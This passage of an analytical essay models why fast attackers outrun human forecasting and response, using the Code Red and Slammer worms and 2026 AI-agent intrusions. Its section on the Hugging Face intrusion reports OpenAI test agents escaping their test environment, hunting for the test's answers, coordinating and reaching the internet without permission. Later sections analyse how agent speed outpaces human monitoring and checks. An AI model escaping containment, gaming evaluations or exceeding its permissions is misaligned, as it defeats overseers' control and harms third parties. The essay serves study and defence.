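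The program also contained the date of its return. On 29 July the computer-security centre CERT/CC issued a *Public Alert about the Code Red worm* (2001), which gave users until 31 July to install the patch. The worm came back at 00:01 GMT on 1 August, "as predicted", according to International Information Programs' *Internet Security Agency Warns of "Code Red" Worm* (2001). By the end of that day it was spreading from about 275,000 addresses.

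Many people had ignored the warning. Each day, Moore, Shannon and claffy checked 10,000 addresses from the July outbreak. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day. The patched share jumped from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned.

### A forecast that beat its critics

Within a month of Code Red, Nicholas Weaver, a graduate student at Berkeley, described a worm that could infect every vulnerable server on the internet in under 15 minutes. In *Flash Worms*, a post to a security mailing list on 16 August, Staniford (2001) argued that a well-prepared worm could do it in under 30 seconds. Staniford suggested that readers might face something of this kind "in the next year or two", and Slammer appeared 17 months later.

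Zalewski (2001) replied the next day that neither figure was believable, because machines on the internet differ and the links between them sometimes fail. The objection was reasonable, and Slammer did slow down when it overloaded the networks it was using, but it still spread in less than 15 minutes.

A year later, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver published the full argument in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). They fitted a growth model to Code Red, calculated how much faster a worm could spread, and concluded that against the fastest kind "no human-mediated counter-response is possible". They recommended a national or international centre for worms and viruses, modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control.

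The trade press covered the paper three months before Slammer. Messmer (2002), in *Researchers predict worm that eats the Internet in 15 minutes*, found that few experts dismissed the idea, though several doubted that such a worm would appear soon. A vice president of security at a Californian bank thought it was hard to imagine but possible. The research arm of one antivirus company said that theory was still a long way from practice. Companies told Messmer that they needed at least a day or two to install a patch. Staniford admitted that there might be little defence against the fastest worms, but he was developing a defence that might be ready by the following February.

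Bradner (2003) wrote after Slammer that even these researchers had been too conservative about speed. This is true of their 15-minute estimate, but Slammer was far slower than their 30-second one. The forecasters later decided that even 30 seconds was far too long. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm that reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in about half a second.

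The 2002 paper predicted the kind of attack but not the particular one. It concentrated on ways to gain speed other than the one Slammer used, and it didn't name the software Slammer attacked.

### Slammer's ten minutes

That software was SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program, along with a smaller version included in several other products. Microsoft (2002) published the flaw and its patch on 24 July 2002, rated the flaw critical, and told administrators to install the patch immediately. It also suggested blocking the affected network port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) where feasible. ESJ's *Killing Slammer Is Not Enough* (2003) reports that David Litchfield, who had discovered the flaw, demonstrated it in a public talk and urged people to patch it "at all costs".

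Slammer started shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, about half past midnight in New York. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Growth slowed after about three minutes because many networks couldn't carry any more of the worm's traffic. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines.

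Slammer did its damage by flooding networks with copies of itself, though it carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. In *Information Security*, Dacey (2003) told the US Congress that the worm had also reportedly shut down an emergency call centre, disrupted two important systems at a nuclear power plant, and infected some of Microsoft's own machines.

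Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was a quick response by human standards. The blocking relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the infection, because the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filters went up.

Not everyone without the patch had been careless. Microsoft's instructions warned that installing another fix afterwards could overwrite it. *Patch and Pray* describes a group of six hospitals where doctors had to go back to paper records when the network went down. The group's technology chief received fixes every day and thought it safer to wait until Microsoft had certified them in a larger update. According to Berinato, the network would have failed even if the hospitals had installed every recommended patch. Installing a patch carries an immediate risk, and a general forecast of fast worms gives no reason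 to take that risk with a particular patch on a particular day.

### What a minute's delay costs

Staniford and colleagues used the same equation for worms that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. Each infected machine keeps trying addresses at random. At first nearly every vulnerable machine it reaches is still healthy, but later most of them already have the worm. The share of vulnerable machines infected at time *t* is

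*i*(*t*) = *e*^(*β*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + *e*^(*β*(*t* − *T*)))

*e* is the constant 2.718…, and *β* is the contact rate, the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. *T* is the time when half of the vulnerable machines are infected, because the formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 when *t* = *T*. Well before *T*, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so the infected share grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Well after *T*, the share levels off near 100%.

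Early in a worm's spread, delaying the response by a time *D* multiplies the number of infected machines by 2^(*D*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. Moore, Paxson and colleagues put *d* at 8.5 seconds for Slammer and about 37 minutes for Code Red.

| Extra delay | Growth of Slammer | Growth of Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.3 times | 0.3% |
| 1 minute | 130 times | 2% |
| 2 minutes | 18,000 times | 4% |
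| 1 hour | almost no machines left to infect | 3 times |

Slammer could double as many times in one minute as Code Red did in four hours and 20 minutes. A phone call to a colleague that made almost no difference during Code Red could have taken up Slammer's whole early phase. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. The real outbreak took longer because overloaded networks slowed the worm's spread.

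The published doubling times are probably too long, so the table understates the effect of a slow response. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that each infected machine reached seven others a minute, and the published 8.5 seconds is roughly the time one machine would take to infect one other. But in the model, newly infected machines start infecting others straight away, so the number doubles every ln 2/7 minutes, or 5.9 seconds. A one-minute delay then multiplies the number of infected machines by about 1,100 (*e*^7) instead of 130. Code Red's 37 minutes has the same fault. Staniford and colleagues' estimate of 1.8 new infections per machine per hour gives a doubling time of 23 minutes, so a one-minute delay increases the number of infected machines by 3% instead of 2%.

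The contact rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so it also shows how much preparation helps. Code Red's rate was 1.8 an hour in July and 0.7 when it returned in August. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the machines between the two outbreaks. Moore, Shannon and claffy's survey suggests that the share was closer to a third. By either estimate, the August worm grew more slowly because owners had already fixed many of the machines.

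Patching half of the machines open to Slammer would have stretched its doubling time to 17 seconds. The worm would then have grown about 12-fold in a minute rather than 130-fold, which is much slower but still too fast for defenders who need an hour to respond. To limit growth to 130-fold in an hour, owners would have had to make the doubling time 60 times longer by patching over 98% of the 75,000 machines, leaving only about 1,250 vulnerable.

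### How fast would a defence have to be?

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly a defence would have to react to contain a worm modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines. They defined reaction time to include detecting the worm, telling everyone taking part in the defence, and switching the defence on.

They compared two ways of containing the worm. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders have to find each newly infected machine. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm, so a single description of the worm is enough to stop every copy. In the first set of simulations, every machine on the internet took part in the defence, which no real defence could come close to achieving.

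A worm that happens to find a few victims early can infect far more machines than average. After four hours with no defence, the average simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines, but one in 20 had infected more than 80%. Moore, Shannon and colleagues therefore ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged a defence by the infection level that 95% of runs stayed below. They considered a defence completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

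| Worm | Limit on infections | Time to react with blacklisting | Time to react with content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 times as fast | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 100 times as fast | not stated | – | 2 minutes |

(*Internet Quarantine* gives the 18 minutes once for a 10% limit and once for 1%. The first fits better, since a worm ten times as fast should leave a tenth of Code Red's two hours, or 12 minutes, for the 1% limit.)

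The 20-minute limit for blacklisting is the average time an infected machine in the simulation took, approximately, to reach another vulnerable one. If the defenders block each machine sooner than that, it infects less than one other on average and the outbreak dies out; otherwise the outbreak keeps growing.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how quickly defenders would have had to act to stop Slammer. Each copy infected a new machine about every 8.5 seconds, so a blacklist would have had to block each infected machine within that time. To hold the worm to 1% of 75,000 machines, content filtering would have had to start within about a minute of the first infection, which is too little time to hold a meeting or, in most organizations, to wake the person responsible.

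Even an instant reaction can fail if the defence has gaps. Moore, Shannon and colleagues next assumed that only some networks would filter traffic. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edge of 75% of customer networks still let Code Red infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines, while filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5% because most traffic passes through them. But against a worm ten times as fast, filters at the 100 largest providers couldn't keep infections below 18%, even when they reacted in less than a second. The worm still spread through the roughly 1% of paths between vulnerable machines that those providers don't carry.

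Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded that a defence has to work automatically, start within minutes, and cover nearly all network paths. They thought this would be very hard to build. Still, detecting a worm and describing it well enough to block it is much easier than understanding the flaw it uses and writing a patch.

Blocking traffic can also do harm. Blocking Slammer caused little disruption because the worm used a port that hardly anyone needed for important communication. If it had travelled as ordinary web traffic, Moore, Paxson and colleagues think that blocking it could have been more disruptive than the worm. Someone would have had to decide whether the danger justified the disruption, as at Knight Capital, and by the time they decided, the worm would already have infected the machines they were trying to protect.

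### Would a better forecast have helped?

The 2002 forecast did not specify when a worm would strike, what it would target or who would write it. Even knowing the date achieves little on its own. When Code Red returned, users knew the hour, the software at risk and the remedy, yet the worm still spread from about 275,000 addresses. Knowing the date also doesn't make anyone react faster. An administrator who was awake and waiting for Slammer, but whose procedure took an hour, would have been about 50 minutes too late.

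The date of an attack is more useful if people also know the target, because they can then act before the attack starts. Dacey describes the Blaster worm, which appeared in August 2003 and was programmed to attack a Microsoft update website on 16 August. Microsoft disabled the site before the attack could begin. Code Red's planned attack on the White House website failed in a similar way. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, explain that the worm was aimed at one fixed numerical address, which made the attack trivially easy to disable. These measures dealt with attacks whose time and target were known, but they did not stop either worm from spreading.

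Slammer's defenders would have gained most from knowing its target in advance. Microsoft had publicly named the vulnerable software six months earlier, but CERT/CC reported 11,155 security flaws between 1995 and mid-2003, and administrators couldn't treat each one as the next disaster. If they had known which flaw mattered, many could have blocked a little-used port for a few months with almost no disruption. Speed also made the target harder to guess. Slow worms had trouble finding victims among rare programs, so attackers had mostly needed popular ones. Moore, Paxson and colleagues point out that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour.

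Knowing who wrote the worm would have helped only before its release, when the police could have arrested the author. After that, the copies spread on their own. Nobody has claimed responsibility, and *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same team as the first analysis, found very few clues to the author's identity or motive.

Detailed warnings can help attackers as well as defenders. Staniford took some criticism for describing how a fast worm would work, and a spokesman for the antivirus company Kaspersky told Messmer that the researchers would be "half-guilty" if one appeared. After Slammer, Litchfield wondered whether demonstrating the flaw had been wise, though the published example had probably saved the worm's author only about 20 minutes.

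The difficulty did not come from the worm being clever. The program was 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four English sentences, and it did the same thing on every machine it reached, without adapting to defences. *Slammer Worm Dissection* calls its speed its "most novel feature", and researchers had predicted even that. Slammer is therefore about as pure a real-world case of the reaction effect as there is.

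The episode also shows how much defenders gain when a fast opponent can't think. The filters put up within the hour kept working because the worm continued to send the same message through the same port.

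## Do AI agents that break into networks use new plans or old ones faster?

Unlike Slammer, an AI agent can notice that an attempt has failed and try something else. In a 2026 campaign against medical organisations in Argentina, an agent changed its tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt to get in, according to CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives CrowdStrike's estimate that AI agents can run about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a few dozen for a person.

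These agents are language models with software that lets them run commands, read the results and choose the next step. Unlike trading programs and worms, they could therefore come up with plans that defenders haven't thought of.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an early large case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Seceon's *The First AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, a summary by a security vendor, reports at least four successful break-ins. According to PointGuard AI's *Anthropic Breach*, also from a vendor, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

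### How fast the intrusions are

Many of the 2026 cases involve ARTEX, a freely available program for testing a network's security. Its user names a target and connects an AI model, and the agents do the rest. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* covers Google's investigation of attacks that used ARTEX, and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes an FBI alert from 13 November. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre ran the program in a laboratory.

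Other figures come from Microsoft, Amazon, and Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes the Microsoft case. In the Unit 42 case, the agent also left the victim an 80-page report on the weaknesses it had exploited.

| Part of the attack | Time | Who measured it | Sells defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to spread within the network, criminal intrusions in 2025 | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike | Yes |
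| Search for exposed credentials to extraction of secrets, one case | 5 minutes | Microsoft | Yes |
| Whole attack on a decoy system | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon | Yes |
| First compromised account to deep access, one ARTEX campaign | usually about 4 hours, 15 minutes at the fastest | Google | Yes |
| Whole intrusion, one case | 10 hours | Unit 42 | Yes |
| First targeting to privileged access, some ARTEX intrusions | under 3 hours | FBI | No |
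| Takeover of an outdated server in a laboratory | 35 minutes | Dutch cyber centre | No |

CrowdStrike's 29-minute average is weak evidence about AI agents. According to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), the average covers criminal intrusions in general, so it includes attacks by people. Business Standard gives the 2021 average as 98 minutes, but the figures don't show how much of the fall since then is due to AI.

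The fastest cases are also a poor guide to typical ones. In the campaign that Google investigated, the usual time was 16 times the shortest. Security vendors benefit from alarming numbers, but the FBI and the Dutch centre, which don't sell defences, also give figures between half an hour and a few hours.

The amount of work an agent completes may be a better measure of its speed. If "a few dozen" commands means 30 to 60, CrowdStrike's estimate makes an agent 25 to 50 times as fast as a person. A similar ratio comes from an intrusion in September 2026 at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that looks for software flaws and warns the owners. WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026) reports that the agent wrote 990 small programs in about 26 hours, and that DIVD thinks a person would have written a few dozen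 at most.

These ratios probably overstate *k*, because an agent may use ten commands where an expert would need one. Even so, they are far below 1,000, so today's intrusions show what a modest speed advantage can do in systems that also run in parallel and differ from people in other ways.

### Mostly old weaknesses

According to Eurasia Review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced on 24 November 2026 that attackers had been using AI much more often since September. In many of the cases it studied, they exploited known weaknesses, but more quickly, persistently and cheaply than before. Google likewise found that attackers still got in through stolen credentials and unpatched flaws. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told Business Standard that AI had helped criminals "industrialise existing tradecraft" more than it had created new kinds of crime.

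Attackers can keep using a known flaw until someone fixes it. The iXBT article cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations took a median of 43 days in 2026 to completely fix a flaw that attackers were already using, up from 32 a year earlier. Attackers are much quicker. Of the attacks CrowdStrike (2026) observed in the first half of the year on flaws with a published working demonstration, 88% came within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication.

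Most attempts still fail. Enterprise DNA describes a campaign, also investigated by Unit 42, in which an agent tried known flaws on more than 460 systems. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, about one per 150 targets. A person who spent a day on each target would work for about seven months per success, and would probably give up or choose targets more carefully. An agent's 150 attempts would cost €300 if each cost €2, as the Dutch centre's laboratory attack did.

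The agents can also be clumsy. Google found signs that ARTEX's agents had overwritten each other's work. DIVD, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), called the intrusion it suffered "loud and very very messy." The agent had interfered with one of its own attacks, and the detailed explanations it left in its code comments made the investigators' work easier.

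An agent's speed can reveal that it isn't a person. Google recorded one agent carrying out 27 operations in 23 seconds, unlike a person working at a keyboard. Google expects such signs to become rarer as agents and their users improve.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well they could find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The agents got out of the test environment and went looking for the answers to the test. McKerchar's *When the attacker is an AI agent* compares them to a student who steals the teacher's answer key.

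Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over almost 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour. That is about a ninth of CrowdStrike's figure of 1,500 an hour, but a person running 40 commands an hour for eight hours a day would need 55 working days to do as much.

Most of those actions achieved nothing, writes David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, in a commentary for SC Media. He thinks the agents' main advantage was that they could keep going through thousands of failures. A human attacker has to decide how long a target is worth pursuing. Mytton also reports that Hugging Face thinks a capable person could have found the same flaws.

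That view supports the argument from equal quality, but it doesn't mean that anyone had already found the flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents discovered and exploited several that were previously unknown. OpenAI also calls the coordination between agents in separate tests unexpected, although an internal team had already noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

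The July intrusion was partly foreseeable from what OpenAI had already seen. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research environment. Staff traced it to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, they took the affected system offline and made changes, and the tests resumed two days later.

The activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion started on 8 July. OpenAI detected suspicious behaviour on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, and began containing it the next day. Faster alarms alone wouldn't have prevented this, since people had already investigated an alarm and judged that the test could continue.

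### Which part of the response is slow?

Security teams sometimes use a "1-10-60" rule, which gives them one minute to detect an attack, ten to investigate it and sixty to deal with it. At DIVD, the stages took very different amounts of time.

| Stage at DIVD | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack to the alarm | 15 minutes | 1% |
| Alarm to the first action | 19 hours | 67% |
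| First action to closing all access | 9 hours | 32% |

WATTBA takes these times from the full forensic report of November 2026. Earlier accounts gave 19 minutes for detection, which makes almost no difference to the total. The stages add up to about 28 hours, slightly more than the 26 hours that WATTBA says the attacker was inside.

Responding to the alarm within an hour would have saved DIVD 18 hours, compared with 15 minutes for an instant alarm. The attack began in the evening and DIVD relies mostly on volunteers, which may explain much of the delay. During that time, the attacker had an agent that could take over an administrator's session 1.3 seconds after login. Even an alert volunteer could not have reacted that fast, but someone who acted within an hour could have prevented much of what came later.

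Hugging Face's systems also detected the attack while it was under way. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the alerts arrived over a weekend with the wrong severity, and nobody on call was paged. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Once people were involved, Hugging Face had AI agents go through the attacker's log and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

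Detection can be the slow stage too. In International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, describes an attack on an unnamed customer. He says the agents stole data and encrypted the company's files in 14 minutes, and the company noticed after about four and a half hours. No one has independently confirmed the case. If Kennedy's account is right, the attack had been over for more than four hours before the company could start deciding how to respond.

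### Flaws that nobody had found

The Hugging Face agents weren't the only ones to find something new. In November 2026, Amazon described a campaign against universities in East Asia in which several long attempts failed, but another led to the discovery and use of an unknown flaw. Google had reported in May that attackers had exploited a previously unknown flaw with help from AI. The attacker at DIVD used two unknown flaws in the institute's helpdesk software, but neither WATTBA nor Help Net Security attributes their discovery to the agent, and the attacker may have known about them beforehand.

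Defenders also find flaws this way. In October 2026, the makers of PHP issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language.

Finding a flaw that nobody knew about doesn't always take special cleverness. Tastan Sevinc (2026), in *Dutch cyber officials warn AI accelerating discovery of software vulnerabilities*, quotes the head of a Dutch association of security chiefs as saying that AI was finding flaws in twenty-year-old systems. Jaya Baloo, whose company AISLE had found more than 200 flaws with AI, said that older and cheaper models could have found the same serious ones. If Baloo is right, many of these flaws survived because nobody had taken the time to look. Similarly, in the 3SUM result, a machine could easily try an approach that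 people might not have thought worth their time.

Such searches also produce many reports that don't lead to a fix. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites XBOW, an automated testing system that submitted nearly 1,060 reports of flaws. The owners had confirmed and resolved 130 of them, or about 12%.

For defenders, though, an ordinary flaw that nobody has reported is much worse than one on a public list. They can predict the kind of plan, that attackers will sometimes use unknown flaws, but they have no patch to install.

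AI can also make an attacker harder to predict without new methods. Northwave's *How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain* (2026) describes an extortion case in which AI sped up the attacker and also gave them abilities and routes into the victim's systems that they would otherwise have lacked. The FBI likewise warns that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once. A forecaster who judges a criminal group by what its members could do last year will therefore underestimate it, even if it uses only well-known techniques. The added ability comes from the AI's knowledge as much as from its speed.

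### Is a search through known options a new plan?

An agent may combine familiar moves in an unfamiliar sequence. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and each step can use any of 50 known techniques. There are 50^5, or about 312 million, possible sequences. A defender could list all 50 techniques in an afternoon but couldn't prepare separately for every sequence.

The attacker doesn't have to search all 312 million, because each attempt shows whether that step works. If one technique works at each stage and there are no dead ends, the attacker needs at most 5 × 50 = 250 attempts. At 1,500 an hour, that takes ten minutes. A person making 40 an hour could do the same search in a little over six hours.

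Real networks have many dead ends, and each one lengthens the search. When a search grows from 250 attempts to 17,600, a person will usually give up, even if they could finish it in principle. Whether anyone finds the route then depends on an agent's speed and persistence.

OpenAI reports that its agents combined weaknesses into routes that may not be apparent to someone who assesses each weakness separately. So a plan can be new even when every part of it is old. This novelty is modest, since people could understand the route afterwards and could have found it themselves by running the same search on their own systems.

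It also matters when the plan is made. In work covered by Security Magazine, researchers at the security company Sysdig asked whether the attacker in one automated intrusion had written the script beforehand or AI had developed it during the attack. Anyone who obtained a finished script could read the plan in it, as researchers could with Code Red's return date. If an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, the full sequence doesn't exist until the attack is nearly over, and even the person who started the agent can't say what it will be.

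The defender still knows some things about the route that hold whatever order the agent's steps come in. DIVD didn't know about the two flaws in its helpdesk software and couldn't have predicted the agent's 990 programs. But it had divided its network into separate parts, which kept the agent from getting any deeper.

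## When does speed make a foreseeable plan effectively unforeseeable?

People may be able to forecast a fast agent's plan and still lose to it, because making the forecast takes longer than carrying out the plan. Whether this happens depends on how much of the plan runs at the agent's speed, how many moves the agent makes before anyone next checks, and whether people can finish the forecast and respond before the result becomes irreversible.

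Each condition has a simple formula that follows from the definitions of *k* and the check interval. These formulas are rough models that don't come from the research literature, and nobody has fitted them to data, so they are better for seeing which quantities matter than for predicting what a real system would do.

### How much of the plan speeds up

A plan takes some thinking, *H* hours of it, and some waiting, *W* hours, for things like deliveries, chemical reactions and other people's replies. Speed shortens only the thinking, so the clock time is

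*T* = *H*/*k* + *W*

A plan that needs 1,000 hours of thought and 100 hours of waiting would take a person 1,100 hours without a break. At *k* = 1,000, the thinking takes one hour and the whole plan takes 101 hours, which is only about eleven times faster. If the plan needs only 0.1 hours (six minutes) of waiting, it takes 1.1 hours, about 900 times faster than the person.

The table shows how many times faster than a person the system finishes a plan with 1,000 hours of thought.

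| Waiting | *k* = 10 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 5.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 hours | 9.2 | 92 | 101 |
| 0.1 hours | 10 | 909 | 9,902 |

This is Amdahl's law again, with the outside world as the part that doesn't speed up. The greatest possible speed-up is 1 + *H*/*W*, and a system gets half of it when *k* equals *H*/*W*. In the first row, *H*/*W* is 10, so a system reaches the halfway point at *k* = 10. At 25 to 50 times human speed, roughly the pace of the intrusion agents of 2026, it would finish the plan eight or nine times faster than a person. So when a plan involves a lot of waiting, a modest speed ratio gives most of the benefit, and the enormous ratios derived from transistor speeds add almost nothing.

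Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the same limit with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times faster.

But an agent can keep thinking while it waits. At *k* = 1,000, a wait of 100 clock hours gives it 100,000 hours of thinking time, or about 50 working years. It can use that time to prepare for every possible result or to look for a better plan. A slow environment therefore weakens the reaction effect and may strengthen the novelty effect.

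Whether people can foresee a plan also depends on when the waiting happens and whether the waiting is visible. If the agent does all its thinking in secret, people can start forecasting only when it takes its first visible step. Human conspirators can also plan in secret, but 1,000 hours of thought takes a person about six months of full-time work. An agent at *k* = 1,000 can have an equally well-prepared plan for an opportunity that appeared an hour ago.

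### How many moves fall between two checks

If an agent makes *r* moves an hour and people look every *C* hours, then *n* = *rC* moves happen between one check and the next. If people forecast each move correctly with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that they get the whole run right is

*p*^*n*

| Accuracy per move | Run of 7 moves | Run of 50 moves | Moves until the chance falls to half |
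|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 99% | 93% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% | 693 |

To do equally well over ten times as many moves, a forecaster has to make about a tenth as many errors per move. Checking more often can also compensate for the extra moves, but it soon becomes impractical. If a forecaster predicts each command with 99% accuracy, the chance that every prediction so far has been right falls to half in less than three minutes for an agent that runs 1,500 commands an hour, compared with an hour and three-quarters for a person who runs 40.

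Checking also takes time. Someone who spends five seconds on each of those 1,500 commands needs two hours to review one hour of activity, and keeps falling further behind. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes a similar "verification gap" in science between what researchers produce and what anyone can check. It starts from a finding by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If people's capacity to check stayed constant, the gap could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. This extrapolation is crude because an agent that can do longer tasks doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more to check, and people's checking tools also improve.

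#### Errors are rarely independent

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the forecast look worse or better than it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the forecaster understands the agent's method and predicts every move correctly, and a 50% chance that they don't and predict each move correctly 80% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 90%, but their chance of predicting fifty moves in a row is about 50%, roughly a hundred times what it would be if the predictions were independent. Slammer was an extreme case, because anyone who had seen the worm make one move knew all the others.

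In other plans, each step is harder to forecast than the last. An intruder's fifth move may depend on whether a password worked at the fourth, which the agent knows by then but the forecaster doesn't. If a forecaster is 90% accurate on every move, the chance of getting seven moves right is 48%. If accuracy starts at 90% and drops by one percentage point per move, the chance is 38%. An agent trying to be unpredictable can reduce it further.

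#### The outcome can still be predictable

Multiplying the probabilities of single moves is also little help in predicting where the moves lead, because of Vingean uncertainty. A purposeful agent that finds one route closed takes another, so a thousand different routes can end in the same place, whereas an agent like RandomBlue would mostly wander around. Someone might give any particular route a one-in-a-thousand chance and still be nearly certain that the purposeful agent will end up with an administrator's password.

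Arbital suggests two ways of predicting an agent without knowing its next move. If its past actions share an easily described consequence, that consequence may be a goal, and its future actions will probably share it too. People may also recognise the agent's methods before they know its goals. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, a supervisor who couldn't follow 1,500 commands might notice that the agent had more access after each check than before.

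This kind of forecast doesn't get worse as the agent makes more moves, and may improve, because more moves make the pattern clearer. But a supervisor who misreads the agent's goal can be confident in a wrong forecast. The forecast also doesn't identify which door the agent will try next, and a supervisor who can close only one door needs to know that.

### Whether the forecast and the response finish in time

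Let *F* be the clock time people need to notice a plan and work out where it leads, and *R* the time they then need to decide on a response and carry it out. If *T* is the time until the result becomes irreversible, they can stop the plan only if

*F* + *R* < *T*

Suppose a plan takes an agent 1,000 hours of thought and 10 hours of waiting, and becomes irreversible when it finishes. The forecasters start when the agent does, but they know some shortcuts and need only 50 hours to predict the plan. People then need three days to decide and act, so they finish their response after 122 hours.

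| *k* | Plan finishes after | Forecast, ready after 50 hours | Response, finished after 122 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 210 hours | In time | In time |
| 15 | 77 hours | In time | Too late |
| 100 | 20 hours | Too late | Too late |

At *k* = 15 the plan is unanswerable in time, because people know what is coming but can't stop it. At *k* = 100 it is effectively unforeseeable, because people work it out 30 hours after it is over. The plan becomes unanswerable in time when *k* exceeds *H*/(*F* + *R* − *W*), which is about 9 here, and effectively unforeseeable when *k* exceeds *H*/(*F* − *W*), which is 25. So as an agent gets faster, people lose the ability to respond before they lose the ability to foresee.

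Waiting limits both effects. If this plan needed 60 hours of waiting, it could still finish before the response, but not before the forecast, however large *k* was. If it needed 122 hours or more, it couldn't finish before either.

One could object that only the case at *k* = 100 is a failure of foresight. People foresaw the teacup's fall and Heron's head-on attack, so calling those events unforeseeable confuses being unable to act with not knowing.

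The objection is right, and the distinction matters because the two cases call for different remedies. At *k* = 15, people would still finish their response too late, after 97 hours, if they halved the forecasting time to 25 hours, but they would finish in time, after 74 hours, if they cut the response from three days to one. At *k* = 100, even an instant response would come too late because the forecast alone takes too long.

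In real organisations, it can be harder to separate failing to foresee a plan from failing to respond in time. Few people will pay for forecasts that nobody can act on, so a plan that nobody could respond to in time may also go unforeseen because no one looked. How good a forecast has to be also depends on the available responses. An office needs to know which account is responsible if it can block a single account, but if it can only switch everything off, it just needs to know that something is badly wrong.

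A plan's result may become irreversible well before the plan ends, as in a data theft, or well after, as in a market where the exchange can still cancel trades.

The same formula applies to whole societies, where *R* may be years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists decisions that rapid AI progress might force on the world, such as what rights digital beings should have and who owns newly valuable resources in space. It argues that people would have to make these decisions much faster than their institutions are designed for, with little time for long debate or trial and error. These problems are foreseeable, since the essay already describes them. But if a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and the matter is settled in two, the forecast helps only those who start negotiating before the issue forces them to.

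### How much waiting could a fast mind avoid?

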